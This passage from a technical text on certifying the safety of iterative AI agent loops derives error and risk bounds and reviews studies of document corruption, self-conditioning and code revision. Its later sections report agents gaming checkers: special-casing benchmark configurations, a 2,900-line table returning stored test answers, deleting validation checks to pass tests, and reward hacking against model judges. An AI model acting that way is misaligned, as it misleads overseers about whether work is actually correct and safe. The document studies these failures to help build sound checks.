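Here α is the guaranteed rate of progress, and B measures the harm from errors in what the agents know about each other's parts. As K grows, the first term goes to zero and the bound approaches B/α, the *error floor*. If the agents' information is exact, B is zero and the average gap shrinks to zero.

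The theorem needs three conditions at every state the run reaches:

- An agent's information about its effect on the other parts has a bounded error, both for its best possible change and, on average, for the change it proposes.
- Each agent's search captures, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that it believes is available.
- If the solution is not optimal, the improvements that agents could make separately add up to at least a fixed fraction of the gap.

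The third condition rules out traps in which no agent can improve anything alone. For example, if two software modules share an interface and any improvement requires editing both at once, the loop can settle on a poor design.

Ilin and Richtárik tested the theorem on routes for nine robots on a grid with walls. Three agents running the open model GPT-OSS-120B controlled three robots each. Each plan's score was its total delivery time plus 100 for each collision, with a similar penalty for each robot that failed to arrive. Lower scores were better, and the best possible score on the first map was 144. Any plan with a collision or an undelivered robot scores at least 100 above the optimum, so every plan with a smaller gap is safe.

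This link means that a convergence result also limits how often runs end with an unsafe plan. If the average gap is at most 5, at most 5% of runs can end with one, because each unsafe run has a gap of at least 100.

The measured constants are too weak to guarantee a collision-free plan. The agents captured about two thirds of the available improvement, the fraction in the third condition was at least 0.43, and the information error averaged about 40 per proposal. If the coordinator can accept only one agent's proposal per pass, these figures give α ≈ 0.096, B ≈ 40 and an error floor of about 420, which allows plans with several collisions. This calculation is rough because the theorem requires bounds and most of these figures are averages. In practice, the team found a collision-free plan in every run, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

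The exact checker can certify the final plan by counting its collisions. The convergence theorem is more useful before the run, for estimating how many passes the agents will need.

### What a convergence claim must show

A certificate that relies on convergence should establish the following:

1. **What converges.** The claim should cover the whole state, including files and memory, or explain why the remaining parts can't affect the property. For a random update, it should say whether it concerns every run, the average, or a region around the fixed point, and how large that region is.
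2. **Why it converges.** A proof should name the distance or order and show that the condition holds throughout a set of states that the loop cannot leave. Without a proof, the author should report the number of runs, how the starting states were chosen, and the largest ratio observed as well as the median, and should call the result a measurement.
3. **Where it ends.** Every state in which the loop can settle has to satisfy the safety property. If the argument uses closeness to a safe state, it needs a margin such as the 100 points in the robot example.
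4. **What happens on the way.** A safety property covers every pass. An agent that deletes a database on pass 3 and settles on a harmless state by pass 10 has still violated it.
5. **What happens otherwise.** The loop needs a cap for runs that don't settle, and a way to distinguish a finished task from a stalled one.

With the exact gate, the safety claim for the repair loop holds on every pass, even if the code never stops changing.

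## Bounding how errors add up over passes

With an exact gate, the repair loop's failure rate for one property is zero. Most loops have no such gate, so some risk remains on every pass. Under the original gate, which misses 10% of unsafe edits, the repair loop admits an unsafe edit on 0.5% of passes. To certify a run of up to 20 passes, we have to convert that per-pass rate into a risk for the whole run.

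### From one pass to a whole run

Let ε be the failure rate of one pass and N the cap on passes. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the *union bound*, and it gives

P(a violation in the run) ≤ Nε = 20 × 0.005 = 10%.

The union bound doesn't require the passes to be independent, only that at most 0.5% of all runs have a violation on each pass. If the rate is exactly 0.5%, the total risk over 20 passes ranges from 0.5%, when the same runs fail on every pass, to 10%, when different runs fail on each pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the general form of this range for m components that must all succeed, and note that the guarantee vanishes once the average failure rate reaches 1/m. For 20 passes, that is 5%, the same rate at which the repair loop's model proposes unsafe edits. Without the gate, the union bound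 on the risk would therefore be 100%.

If failures on different passes are independent, the run stays clean with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ = 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905, so the risk is about 9.5%. This is the *product rule*. Even without independence, the risk is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ if the failure rate on each pass, among runs with no violation so far, never exceeds ε. This is because the chance of a clean run equals the chance that the first pass is clean, times the chance that the second is clean given that the first was, and so on. This bound is a good reason to define the per-pass failure rate as conditional on no earlier violation. People usually need to assume independence because they measured ε on fresh tasks and want to use it for a later pass, such as pass 15.

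Both bounds charge for 20 passes, although an average run of the repair loop takes about four. Let T be the number of passes in a run. Pass t takes place in a fraction P(T ≥ t) of runs, and at most ε of those have a violation on it. Adding over all passes,

expected violations per run ≤ ε · [P(T ≥ 1) + P(T ≥ 2) + …] = ε · E[T].

The sum in brackets is the average number of passes, E[T], because a run of five passes contributes to exactly the first five terms. This is a version of *Wald's identity*. The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations. With a 25% chance of finishing on each pass and a cap of 20 passes, E[T] is 3.99, and the risk is at most 2.0%.

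The 10% bound needs only the cap. The lower figure also needs the 25% finishing rate, which depends on the model and the tasks, and it needs ε to hold among the runs still going at each pass. In the earlier case, where a tenth of tasks are nearly impossible, suppose ε is 2.5% on those tasks and 0.5% on the rest. Testing only first passes would give an average ε of 0.7%. The average run lasts 5.2 passes, and multiplying the two gives 3.6%. But the hard tasks nearly always run to the cap and account for 38% of all passes. The true risk is about 5.5%, so 3.6% is not a valid bound.

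The product rule also shows how long a loop can run before its risk becomes unacceptable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the length at which the chance of an error-free run falls to s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% extends the even-odds length from 69 steps to 693. Safety requires a much lower risk than even odds. At 99.5% per pass, the repair loop reaches even odds of a violation after 139 passes, but its risk stays below 1% for only two. Sinha and colleagues call the formula illustrative because it assumes that p is constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake.

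### When a pass inherits earlier errors

A single missing validation check breaks the repair loop's safety property, so counting first violations is enough. Other properties allow some error, such as "at most 5% of the ledger's entries are wrong", and for these the certificate has to track the amount of error.

Let e(t) be the distance between the actual state after t passes and the state that t perfect passes would have produced. On the next pass, the model adds new error of at most ε, which is now an amount and not a probability. Even a perfect pass would also carry the old error forward, multiplied by at most some factor L. By the triangle inequality, the two contributions add up to at most

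e(t+1) ≤ L · e(t) + ε.

Starting from no error, e(1) is at most ε, e(2) is at most ε + Lε, and in general

e(t) ≤ ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

If L is below 1, the sum levels off at ε/(1 − L). If L is 1, it grows by ε on every pass, and above 1 it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

| L | After 5 passes | After 20 passes | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
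| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 4.43 |

If e is the fraction of a document that is wrong, it can't exceed 1, so the last figure is meaningless. After five passes the three cases are still close together, so a short test may not distinguish a loop whose error levels off from one whose error keeps growing.

L depends largely on the task and the information available. An editor who merges files without making mistakes will still copy a wrong amount unchanged, so L equals 1. L can exceed 1 if a single wrong value feeds many others, as an exchange rate does in a spreadsheet. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document work, gives some support for this. It reports that agents did better on Excel files than on any other format when the task was a single operation, but worse than on any other format at the hardest level. It attributes much of the difficulty of long tasks to how tightly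 the parts of a document depend on each other, and less to the number of operations.

The loop usually needs information from outside its own output to bring L below 1, which would make a perfect pass a contraction. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reasoning mode off. The model processed a ledger one record at a time and wrote a running count with each answer. At one step, Serval set the count in the model's previous answer 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the extra 10 was still there 16 to 20 steps later, as expected if L = 1. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

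L can also differ between kinds of error in the same output. In *ExeWorldBench*, Peng, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that build and animate machines in 3D, then had GPT-6 Astra repair the technical errors that stopped some from running. Far more programs ran after the repair, but scores for structure and motion rose only modestly. Unlike a misplaced gear, a crash produces an error message that the next pass can work from.

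The recursion describes the error at the current pass, but a safety property must hold at every pass of the run. Suppose each later pass of the repair loop had a 20% chance of restoring a missing check. The share of runs missing a check at any given pass would level off at about 2.4%, but over 20 passes, 9.5% of runs would have lacked a check at some point. If the code is live, an attacker could exploit the gap while the check is missing, even if a later pass restores it.

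### The drift theorem

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proves a related result for an agent whose behaviour gradually departs from its contract. The amount of drift, D, follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the natural rate of drift, γ is the strength with which enforcement pulls the agent back, and the last term is random noise of size σ. The pull grows in proportion to the drift D and cancels the natural rate when α = γD, so average drift settles at α/γ.

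This is the earlier recursion in continuous time. Over one pass, drift keeps about 1 − γ of its old value and gains about α, so 1 − γ corresponds to L and α to ε. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, drift settles at 0.05, the same value as in the table for L = 0.8.

The theorem also bounds the random variation. Once the process has settled, the probability that D exceeds its average by more than η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). If σ is 0.02 in the same example, the chance that drift is above 0.15 at any given moment is at most 0.7%. By the union bound, the chance that drift is above 0.15 at the end of at least one of 20 passes is at most 13%.

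Bhardwaj and colleagues define drift, D, as a weighted average of two scores between 0 and 1, one for unmet constraints and one for how far recent actions differ from a reference session. Their practical conclusion is that enforcement holds average drift below 1 if γ exceeds α. Since D can't exceed 1 anyway, γ > α alone doesn't rule out any level of drift. The theorem becomes informative when α/γ is much smaller than the drift the application can tolerate.

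The theorem's bound is also only as reliable as the equation. In the equation, correction grows stronger as the agent drifts further, but an agent that has lost its original instructions from its context may respond to correction less. Anyone who uses the theorem in a certificate has to estimate α, γ and σ for their agent and test whether they stay constant. Bhardwaj reports that drift remained below 0.27 in an evaluation of 1,980 sessions with seven models. That result is compatible with the equation, but also with many other processes in which drift stays low.

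### What twenty passes do to a document

Experiments are needed to determine whether a real model's error rate stays constant. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents, each with realistic editing tasks.

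It is hard to know what a document should look like after 20 edits, so the test uses edits that have an exact inverse. In one such edit, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. On the next pass, it merges the files back into date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference after the round trip is an error. A separate program for each field compares the meaning of the two versions. In a recipe, for example, 0.2 kg of butter counts as equal to 200 g, while 800 g lowers the score.

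Each run had ten round trips, or 20 passes. Every pass was a new session, so errors could carry over only through the documents. All 19 models damaged them. After 20 passes, the average score across models was about 50%, and the best three averaged 75%. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 passes. Python was the only field where most models met this standard, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in 11 of the 52 fields.

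Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less over ten round trips than a constant rate of loss would predict. It scored 96.8% after the first trip. If it had kept 96.8% of what remained each time, it would have ended at 0.968¹⁰, or 72%, but it scored 80.9%. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | After 2 passes | After 20, at a constant rate | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
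| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

The constant-rate prediction overestimated the losses of all 19 models, but by very different amounts. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two passes, so a two-pass test could not have told them apart, but they were 16 points apart after 20. Kimi's losses shrank after the first round trip, from 8.9 points to 5.0 and then 3.1, while GPT 5's grew from 8.5 to 10.6 before they began to shrink.

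### Why the average decay slows

The slowing can occur even if each document loses content at a constant rate, so it doesn't show that models make fewer errors in later passes. Suppose that three quarters of the documents are easy and lose nothing, while the rest lose 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip. The average score is 96.8% after one round trip, the same as Gemini's, and 81.4% after ten, close to Gemini's 80.9%. The average falls more slowly over time because the hard documents have less content left to lose on each trip.

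The real mixture is less tidy, since Gemini was ready in only about a fifth of the fields. But any mixture of constant rates produces a curve that flattens, so flattening in an average over 52 fields can't support a certificate for one difficult type of document.

The losses were also sudden. Laban and colleagues counted a round trip as a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points, and found that such failures accounted for about 80% or more of the total loss. Between these failures, a document often came through a round trip nearly intact. One can therefore calculate a rate of critical failures per pass.

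For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure on the first round trip and 38.1% had at least one by the tenth, compared with the 49% that a constant 6.5% rate would produce. Among runs without an earlier failure, the rate fell to about 2% per round trip over the last three. The most likely explanation is again selection, because fragile documents fail first and drop out of the count. GPT 5's rate rose from 14.9% on the first round trip to about 17.5% on the next two. The overall rate can't rise if each document has its own constant rate, so either the rate increased for some documents or the difference is due to chance, which is plausible for a difference this small.

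When the team extended the test to 100 passes for four models by repeating the same edits, decay slowed but none of the models levelled off, and GPT 5.4 fell below 60%. In terms of the recursion, the loop keeps adding errors and has no way to repair them.

Several conditions matter much more in a long test than in a short one. Removing irrelevant documents from GPT 5.4's context raised its score by 0.4 points after two passes and by 6.3 points after 20. Each additional 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) in the document lowered its score by about 0.7 points after two passes and 3.6 after 20. Basic tools for reading and writing files and running code made the four models tested perform slightly worse, though a better-designed agent might have benefited from them. A certificate should therefore state the document size, other context material and tools it covers.

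A gate that counts entries before and after each pass could catch the damage from weaker models, which mostly deleted content. It would miss most of the damage from the strongest models, which mostly left the entries in place but with wrong contents.

These figures don't describe today's best models. The newest GPT model in the experiment dates from March 2026, and OpenAI's models had improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on the same test in 16 months. The loop also had no checker, so the experiment measures what a model does to a document when its output is fed back unchecked.

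### Errors in the context cause more errors

In DELEGATE-52, each pass started with an empty conversation. Many agents keep the conversation from earlier passes, so the model's input also contains its earlier answers, including the wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how this affects the failure rate. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

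Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to include a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

A longer context could cause this by itself. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, controlled what fraction were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the past answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy dropped for both large and small models. They call this *self-conditioning*. A plausible cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the same way it has gone so far, so earlier mistakes make another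 mistake more likely.

Self-conditioning can be added to the recursion. Suppose the new error on each pass is ε + c·e(t), where c measures how strongly old errors encourage new ones. Then

e(t+1) ≤ (L + c) · e(t) + ε.

A loop that neither amplifies nor shrinks its existing errors has L = 1. Setting c = 0.1 raises the factor to 1.1 and the bound after 20 passes from 0.20 to 0.57. A test on clean inputs measures ε but not c.

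Reasoning models did not show the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models that think before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing old reasoning from the context may weaken the influence of earlier turns. For models that don't reason, deleting the history helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

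This removes c but does not change L. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly from its previous value, even if that value was wrong. A model can score perfectly on this measure and still have an earlier mistake in its final total.

The finding also doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of state. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, current agents still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. In a coding loop, the agent's past errors are in the files it has to read, so clearing the conversation won't remove them.

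### One loop can have several failure rates

Serval's ledger experiment measured separate error rates for different parts of a task. The model had to keep count, add two numbers from each record, and recognise any record it had seen before. Each run had 400 steps, and the model's answers stayed in its context.

Over 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. The rate of errors in processing the current record was fairly steady, though Serval could not rule out a modest rise. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates was 0.19% per step in the first half of a run and 1.1% in the second. Assuming the first-half rate stayed constant would predict such an error in 53% of full runs, but 19 of 20 had one. Part of the increase came from the design, since the longest gaps between duplicates could occur only late in a run. But many agents face the same change, because the longer they run, the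 longer ago their early work was done.

Adding text to the context changed the rates again. With a block of irrelevant text before every step, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but processing of the current record was not measurably worse. Relevant text also caused errors. A list of the records already seen reduced mistakes about duplicates but broke the count in every run. Repeating the task's rules before each step led to a mistake about duplicates within 25 steps in all eight runs that used it.

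The method carries over to current agents, but the rates won't, because the model was small and didn't use reasoning. An overall success curve falls with length even when the failure rate is constant, so it can't show whether the rate is rising. To find out, the tester has to count, for each stage of the run and each kind of error, how many runs were clean until then and how many of those failed. Anyone who adds a reminder or a safety instruction to the loop should measure all the rates again, including those for errors the addition wasn't meant to affect.

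### Ten passes of code revision

Shukla and colleagues put secure code through ten passes of "improvement" with GPT-4o, and their results give a rough idea of ε for software. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 early on to 4.7 on passes three to seven and 6.2 at the end. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% within five passes.

The count rose more slowly towards the end. The recursion with 1.45 new vulnerabilities per pass and L = 0.8 gives averages of 2.0, 4.8 and 6.3, very close to the measured ones, and would level off at about 7. But two adjustable numbers can easily be made to fit three averages, and a loop in which the model ran out of code to damage might produce the same figures.

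The type of request had a larger effect. Of the 387 vulnerabilities found, 158 came from requests for new features, 124 from requests for efficiency, 67 from a vague request to improve the code and 38 from requests to make it more secure. Each group had the same number of samples. A failure rate measured with one type of request could therefore be wrong by a factor of four for another. The model introduced vulnerabilities even when asked to make the code more secure, partly because it replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions.

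Samples that became more complex also had more vulnerabilities, about 14.3% more for each 10% increase in complexity. This is weak evidence that ε grows as the code gets harder to follow, because complexity and vulnerabilities could both increase with the number of passes for separate reasons.

### Extra passes can hurt strong models

Better models make fewer errors per pass, but they also have more correct work that another pass could spoil. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) measured the effect of extra passes on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, where a separate decision-maker called Jev either accepted an agent's finished result or sent the agent back for more work. Adding Jev raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 60.0% to 66.4% but lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's from 87.9% to 81.1%. The success rates of the other four models tested also fell.

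An extra pass helps if it fixes more answers than it breaks. GPT-5.4 mini had 40 wrong answers per hundred, and on balance gained about six correct ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had only 12 wrong, and on balance the extra work broke at least one in 13 of its correct answers. In one Sol task, Jev rejected a sheet because of cells the agent had left blank on purpose. With GPT-5.4 mini, Jev caught a cell that contained an unevaluated formula, and the agent replaced the formula with its value.

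A high cap on passes therefore adds risk even with a very capable model. The repair loop avoids some of this risk by ending as soon as all tests succeed. A loop that keeps asking for improvements after the task is finished runs extra passes at full risk with little left to gain.

### The repair loop with a changing rate

All the simple bounds used a failure rate of 0.5%, which the testers measured on tidy code. In the earlier example, each pass had a 10% chance of turning tidy code into tangled code, on which the rate is 2.5%. The risk for the whole run then depends on both the drift and the number of passes. In the last column below, each pass has a 25% chance of finishing the task, whichever kind of code it works on:

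| Failure rate | Risk if all 20 passes run | Risk if the loop stops when finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% on every pass | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% at first, 2.5% once the code is tangled | 27% | 3.6% |
| 2.5% on every pass | 40% | 9.3% |

Stopping early reduces the effect of drift, because most runs end before the code becomes tangled. But the runs that continue to the cap face most of the 27%, and they tend to be on difficult tasks that someone will have to take over.

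The certificate can use the middle row only if its author has evidence for the 10%. Without that evidence, the last row is safe if 2.5% is the highest rate for any code the loop can produce. Using the right-hand column also requires evidence about finishing rates from complete runs on representative tasks. An author with none of this evidence can lower the cap on passes. At the worst-case rate, a cap of four passes keeps the risk below 10% whenever the loop finishes, though at a 25% finishing rate about a third of tasks would be cut off.

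## Allowing for a checker that makes mistakes

The repair loop's 0.5% failure rate assumes that the gate misses 10% of unsafe edits. Testers would usually measure that rate by showing the gate each edit in a collection once. In the loop, the gate judges repeated attempts at the same task, and the model may learn why earlier attempts failed. Both differences can make accepted edits much more likely to be unsafe than a 10% miss rate would imply.

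### Retrying until the checker accepts

Suppose a model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. On each try, let g be the chance of a good output that the checker accepts, and b the chance of a bad one that it accepts. Otherwise the model tries again. The first accepted output is bad with probability

b + (1 − b − g)b + (1 − b − g)²b + … = b/(b + g).

Suppose the repair loop has one failing test left, and an edit can make it pass either by fixing the bug (a good edit) or by removing the validation check that was rejecting the test's input (a bad edit). At the loop's usual rates, b is 0.5%.

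- *Easy task.* The model fixes the bug on 40% of tries. The share of accepted edits that are bad is 0.005/0.405, or 1.2%.
- *Hard task.* The model fixes the bug on 0.5% of tries. The share is 0.005/0.010, or 50%.

The gate is equally good in both cases, but on the hard task there are few good edits for it to accept. A higher cap on passes doesn't change the share of accepted edits that are bad. With 20 passes, 18% of runs on the hard task end with an accepted edit, and half of those edits are bad. So 9% of all runs end with a bad edit, which is within the earlier bound of 10%, but half of the repairs are unsafe for someone who receives only the finished ones.

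Wrong rejections also matter here because they lower g, whereas with an exact gate they only cause delay. If the gate also rejected half of the good edits, the bad share on the hard task would rise to 67%.

A late acceptance is more likely to be wrong than an early one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, 2.4% of the edits accepted on the first pass are bad, compared with 36% of those accepted on the tenth, because nearly all the easy tasks have finished by then. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming problems. They accepted any solution that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and then checked it with more thorough ones. False acceptances rose with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward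 for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

### Feedback reveals what the checker can see

The formula treats b and g as constants, but feedback can change them. Suppose the gate rejects an edit and returns the message "validate_user_input is missing". The model can restore the function, or it can write a function of that name that accepts everything. If the gate checks only for the name, both edits pass. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop keeps any bad edit the gate misses, and the message narrows the search for an edit that passes. If the miss rate rose from 10% to 50% after the first rejection, b would be 2.5% and the bad share on the hard task would be 83%.

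In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) observed this kind of selection with three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The models revised small programs for graphics chips in a loop that kept a new version only if it scored better. After each pass, the model saw the speed and correctness of its program in every measured configuration. Gallego tested the final version once in a hidden configuration. Of 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster in the measured configurations, 16 showed no real gain in the hidden one. Two of the 16 were harmless cases in which the hardware left no room for improvement.

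In one task, a parameter d was always 2 in the measured cases. Opus wrote a special fast path for what it called "the benchmark case". Its program ran eight times faster than the original when d was 2 but 10% slower when d was 3. A Gemini program ran 36 times faster when measured but gave wrong results in the hidden configuration. Another Opus program had no special path but ran at a third of the original speed in a mode that never came up in the model's reasoning, so reading that reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

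It is harder to show that detailed messages make this worse. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, had models fix real software issues using visible tests that a model had written from the issue description. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the visible tests, and 21.8% of them failed the developers' hidden tests. A refinement loop then got 22 more attempts through the visible tests, and 14 of those (64%) failed the hidden tests. The loop ran only on issues where the first attempt had failed the visible tests, so the tasks were probably harder, and b/(b + g) predicts some of the increase even without any learning.

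Ahmed and colleagues also varied the feedback. When the loop hid the test's code, 13 of 18 repaired solutions failed the hidden tests. When it revealed only whether the test had passed, 8 of 14 failed. These samples are too small to show whether the feedback made a difference. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared three levels of feedback over four passes on 55 issues and found no detectable effect, but a reliable test would have needed seven to nine times as many. The evidence that loops select for errors the checker misses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that informative feedback speeds this up.

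### When the score rises and quality falls

A loop can also discard good work because the checker scores worse work higher. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined the same features in ways the written specification already required.

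In one run, the agent Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Some of the gap between visible and hidden test results reflects the difficulty of the tasks. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. Adding visible tests that combined features cut it from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

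Researchers had described the effect earlier with model judges. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays five times while another copy of the model scored each version. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, but human graders' scores fell on the last revision. A judge that saw each essay without the conversation gave scores that stayed close to the human graders' scores. The shared conversation history therefore seems to have inflated the scores, on top of any weakness from using the same model as writer and judge. The gap between judge and human scores was smaller with GPT-4.

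A model trained against a judge that makes mistakes can learn to exploit them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would approve. Giving the judge the correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This result shows what can happen under strong pressure on a judge, but it doesn't predict how a 20-pass agent loop will behave, because the loop doesn't change the model's weights.

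### Static analysis and protected code

SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the source of the deleted validate_user_input function, compares several gates on the same kind of loop. Chen and colleagues first ran GPT-4o on small programs without a gate, in 96 chains of ten passes each. According to the static analyser Semgrep, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The share was 52.8% when the prompts asked for new features and 28.6% even when they asked for better security.

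The comparison of the gates used a different model, GPT-5-Nano. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the first and last versions for hidden security defects (those that static analysis tends to miss). Its verdicts were never fed back into the loop.

| Gate | Chains with more serious Semgrep findings | Chains with more hidden defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests only | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Semgrep only | 0% | 20.8% |
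| Tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The percentages correspond to counts out of 96 chains. Adding the Semgrep gate raised the number with more hidden defects from 12 to 20, which could be chance. The fall to 2 is much harder to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that clean scans led the model to make larger rewrites, but the total amount of code changed was almost the same with the gate as without it. The safer conclusion is that the gate did not reduce the defects Semgrep can't detect.

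SCAFFOLD-CEGIS adds an explicit list of protected elements. It finds them in three ways:

- It looks for functions with names such as validate_ or sanitize_, and for functions that stand between user input and a sensitive operation such as a database query.
- It matches known defensive patterns, such as raising an error when input is invalid.
- It applies fixed rules for each type of task, such as requiring that user input never becomes part of a database command.

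The gate accepts an edit only if the tests pass, Semgrep's findings have not increased, the edit is within a size limit, and the most important protected elements are intact. After a rejection, another component turns the failure into advice for the next try.

Chen and colleagues report "100% safety monotonicity" for the system, which means only that the number of serious Semgrep findings never rose from one pass to the next. The gate enforces this, and the plain Semgrep gate also scored 100%. The 2.1% figure is better evidence of security, although it depends on another model's judgment and comes from 24 single-file programs.

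Two features of the design would weaken a certificate. The system searches the current code for protected elements again on every pass, and it can downgrade an element from mandatory to advisory if edits keep violating it and the system eventually accepts one. A model that keeps proposing such edits could therefore gradually weaken the protection. The repair loop avoids this by using a list of protected elements that is set before the first pass and doesn't change.

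The advice given after rejections should also be tested separately. The model went on to repair 23% of rejected edits without advice and 53% with it, but that comparison did not include a count of hidden defects. Some of the extra repairs may therefore have satisfied the gate without fixing the problem.

### Using one test set for many passes

Reusing tests weakens the guarantee they provide by an amount that testers can calculate. Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs at random from the situations a program will face. A program that fails in a fraction q of those situations passes all the tests with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 0.3%. If a program passes, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.3%.

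This reasoning requires that nobody used the tests to write the program. But in a loop, test results from earlier passes shape later versions. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple way to account for this. If the loop learns about the tests only through k bits of feedback, there are at most 2ᵏ possible feedback histories. Once we fix the model's random choices, each history leads to one final version. By the union bound, the chance of being misled is then at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a single version chosen in advance.

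With H possible histories, passing all 1,000 tests shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below (ln H + 3)/1000. For 20 passes, this gives:

| What the loop learns after each pass | Possible histories | Bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1 | 0.3% |
| Whether all tests passed, stopping at the first success | 20 | 0.6% |
| Whether this version beat the best so far | About 1 million | 1.7% |
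| How many tests passed | About 10⁶⁰ | 14% |
| The result of every test | 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ | None |

The 95% is calculated over all runs, including those that end without passing. On hard tasks, where few runs pass, well over 5% of the versions that pass can be bad. The bounds also require tests to be drawn at random, which is not how most hand-written test suites are made.

The third row uses a version of the *Ladder*, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The original Ladder publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reduces the feedback to a single bit and tests this version on research agents that ran on Claude Opus. With 5,000 test examples and at most 50 submissions, the margin of error on a model's accuracy grew from 2.4 percentage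 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. Agents that received the one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary reuse often does much less damage. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which gains on heavily reused benchmarks mostly carried over to fresh data. They also induced overfitting deliberately, by giving agents access to the test data and telling them to maximise the score by any means. In that experiment, 38 of 102 saved versions scored more than 10% better on the test data than on held-out data.

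A gate that reports several scores, such as security, speed and readability, reveals more about its tests than one that reports a single score. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that when users can weight the criteria as they like, the number of test examples needed for k submissions can grow with √k, compared with log k for a single score. In attacks on four language-model benchmarks, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused tests but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials when the attacker received feedback on separate tasks, and in 49% when the attacker received a single score. They leave open how often this happens without an attacker.

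### Fresh tests, hidden tests and limited feedback

Fresh tests are the cleanest remedy. If the testers draw 1,000 new examples after the loop has finished, the 0.3% bound applies again, but they can use each set only once. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) states in its protocol that held-out results become feedback when they guide a later revision, and that the revision needs a fresh evaluation. Even sending a failed program back to the loop with only the words "try again" uses up part of the test set.

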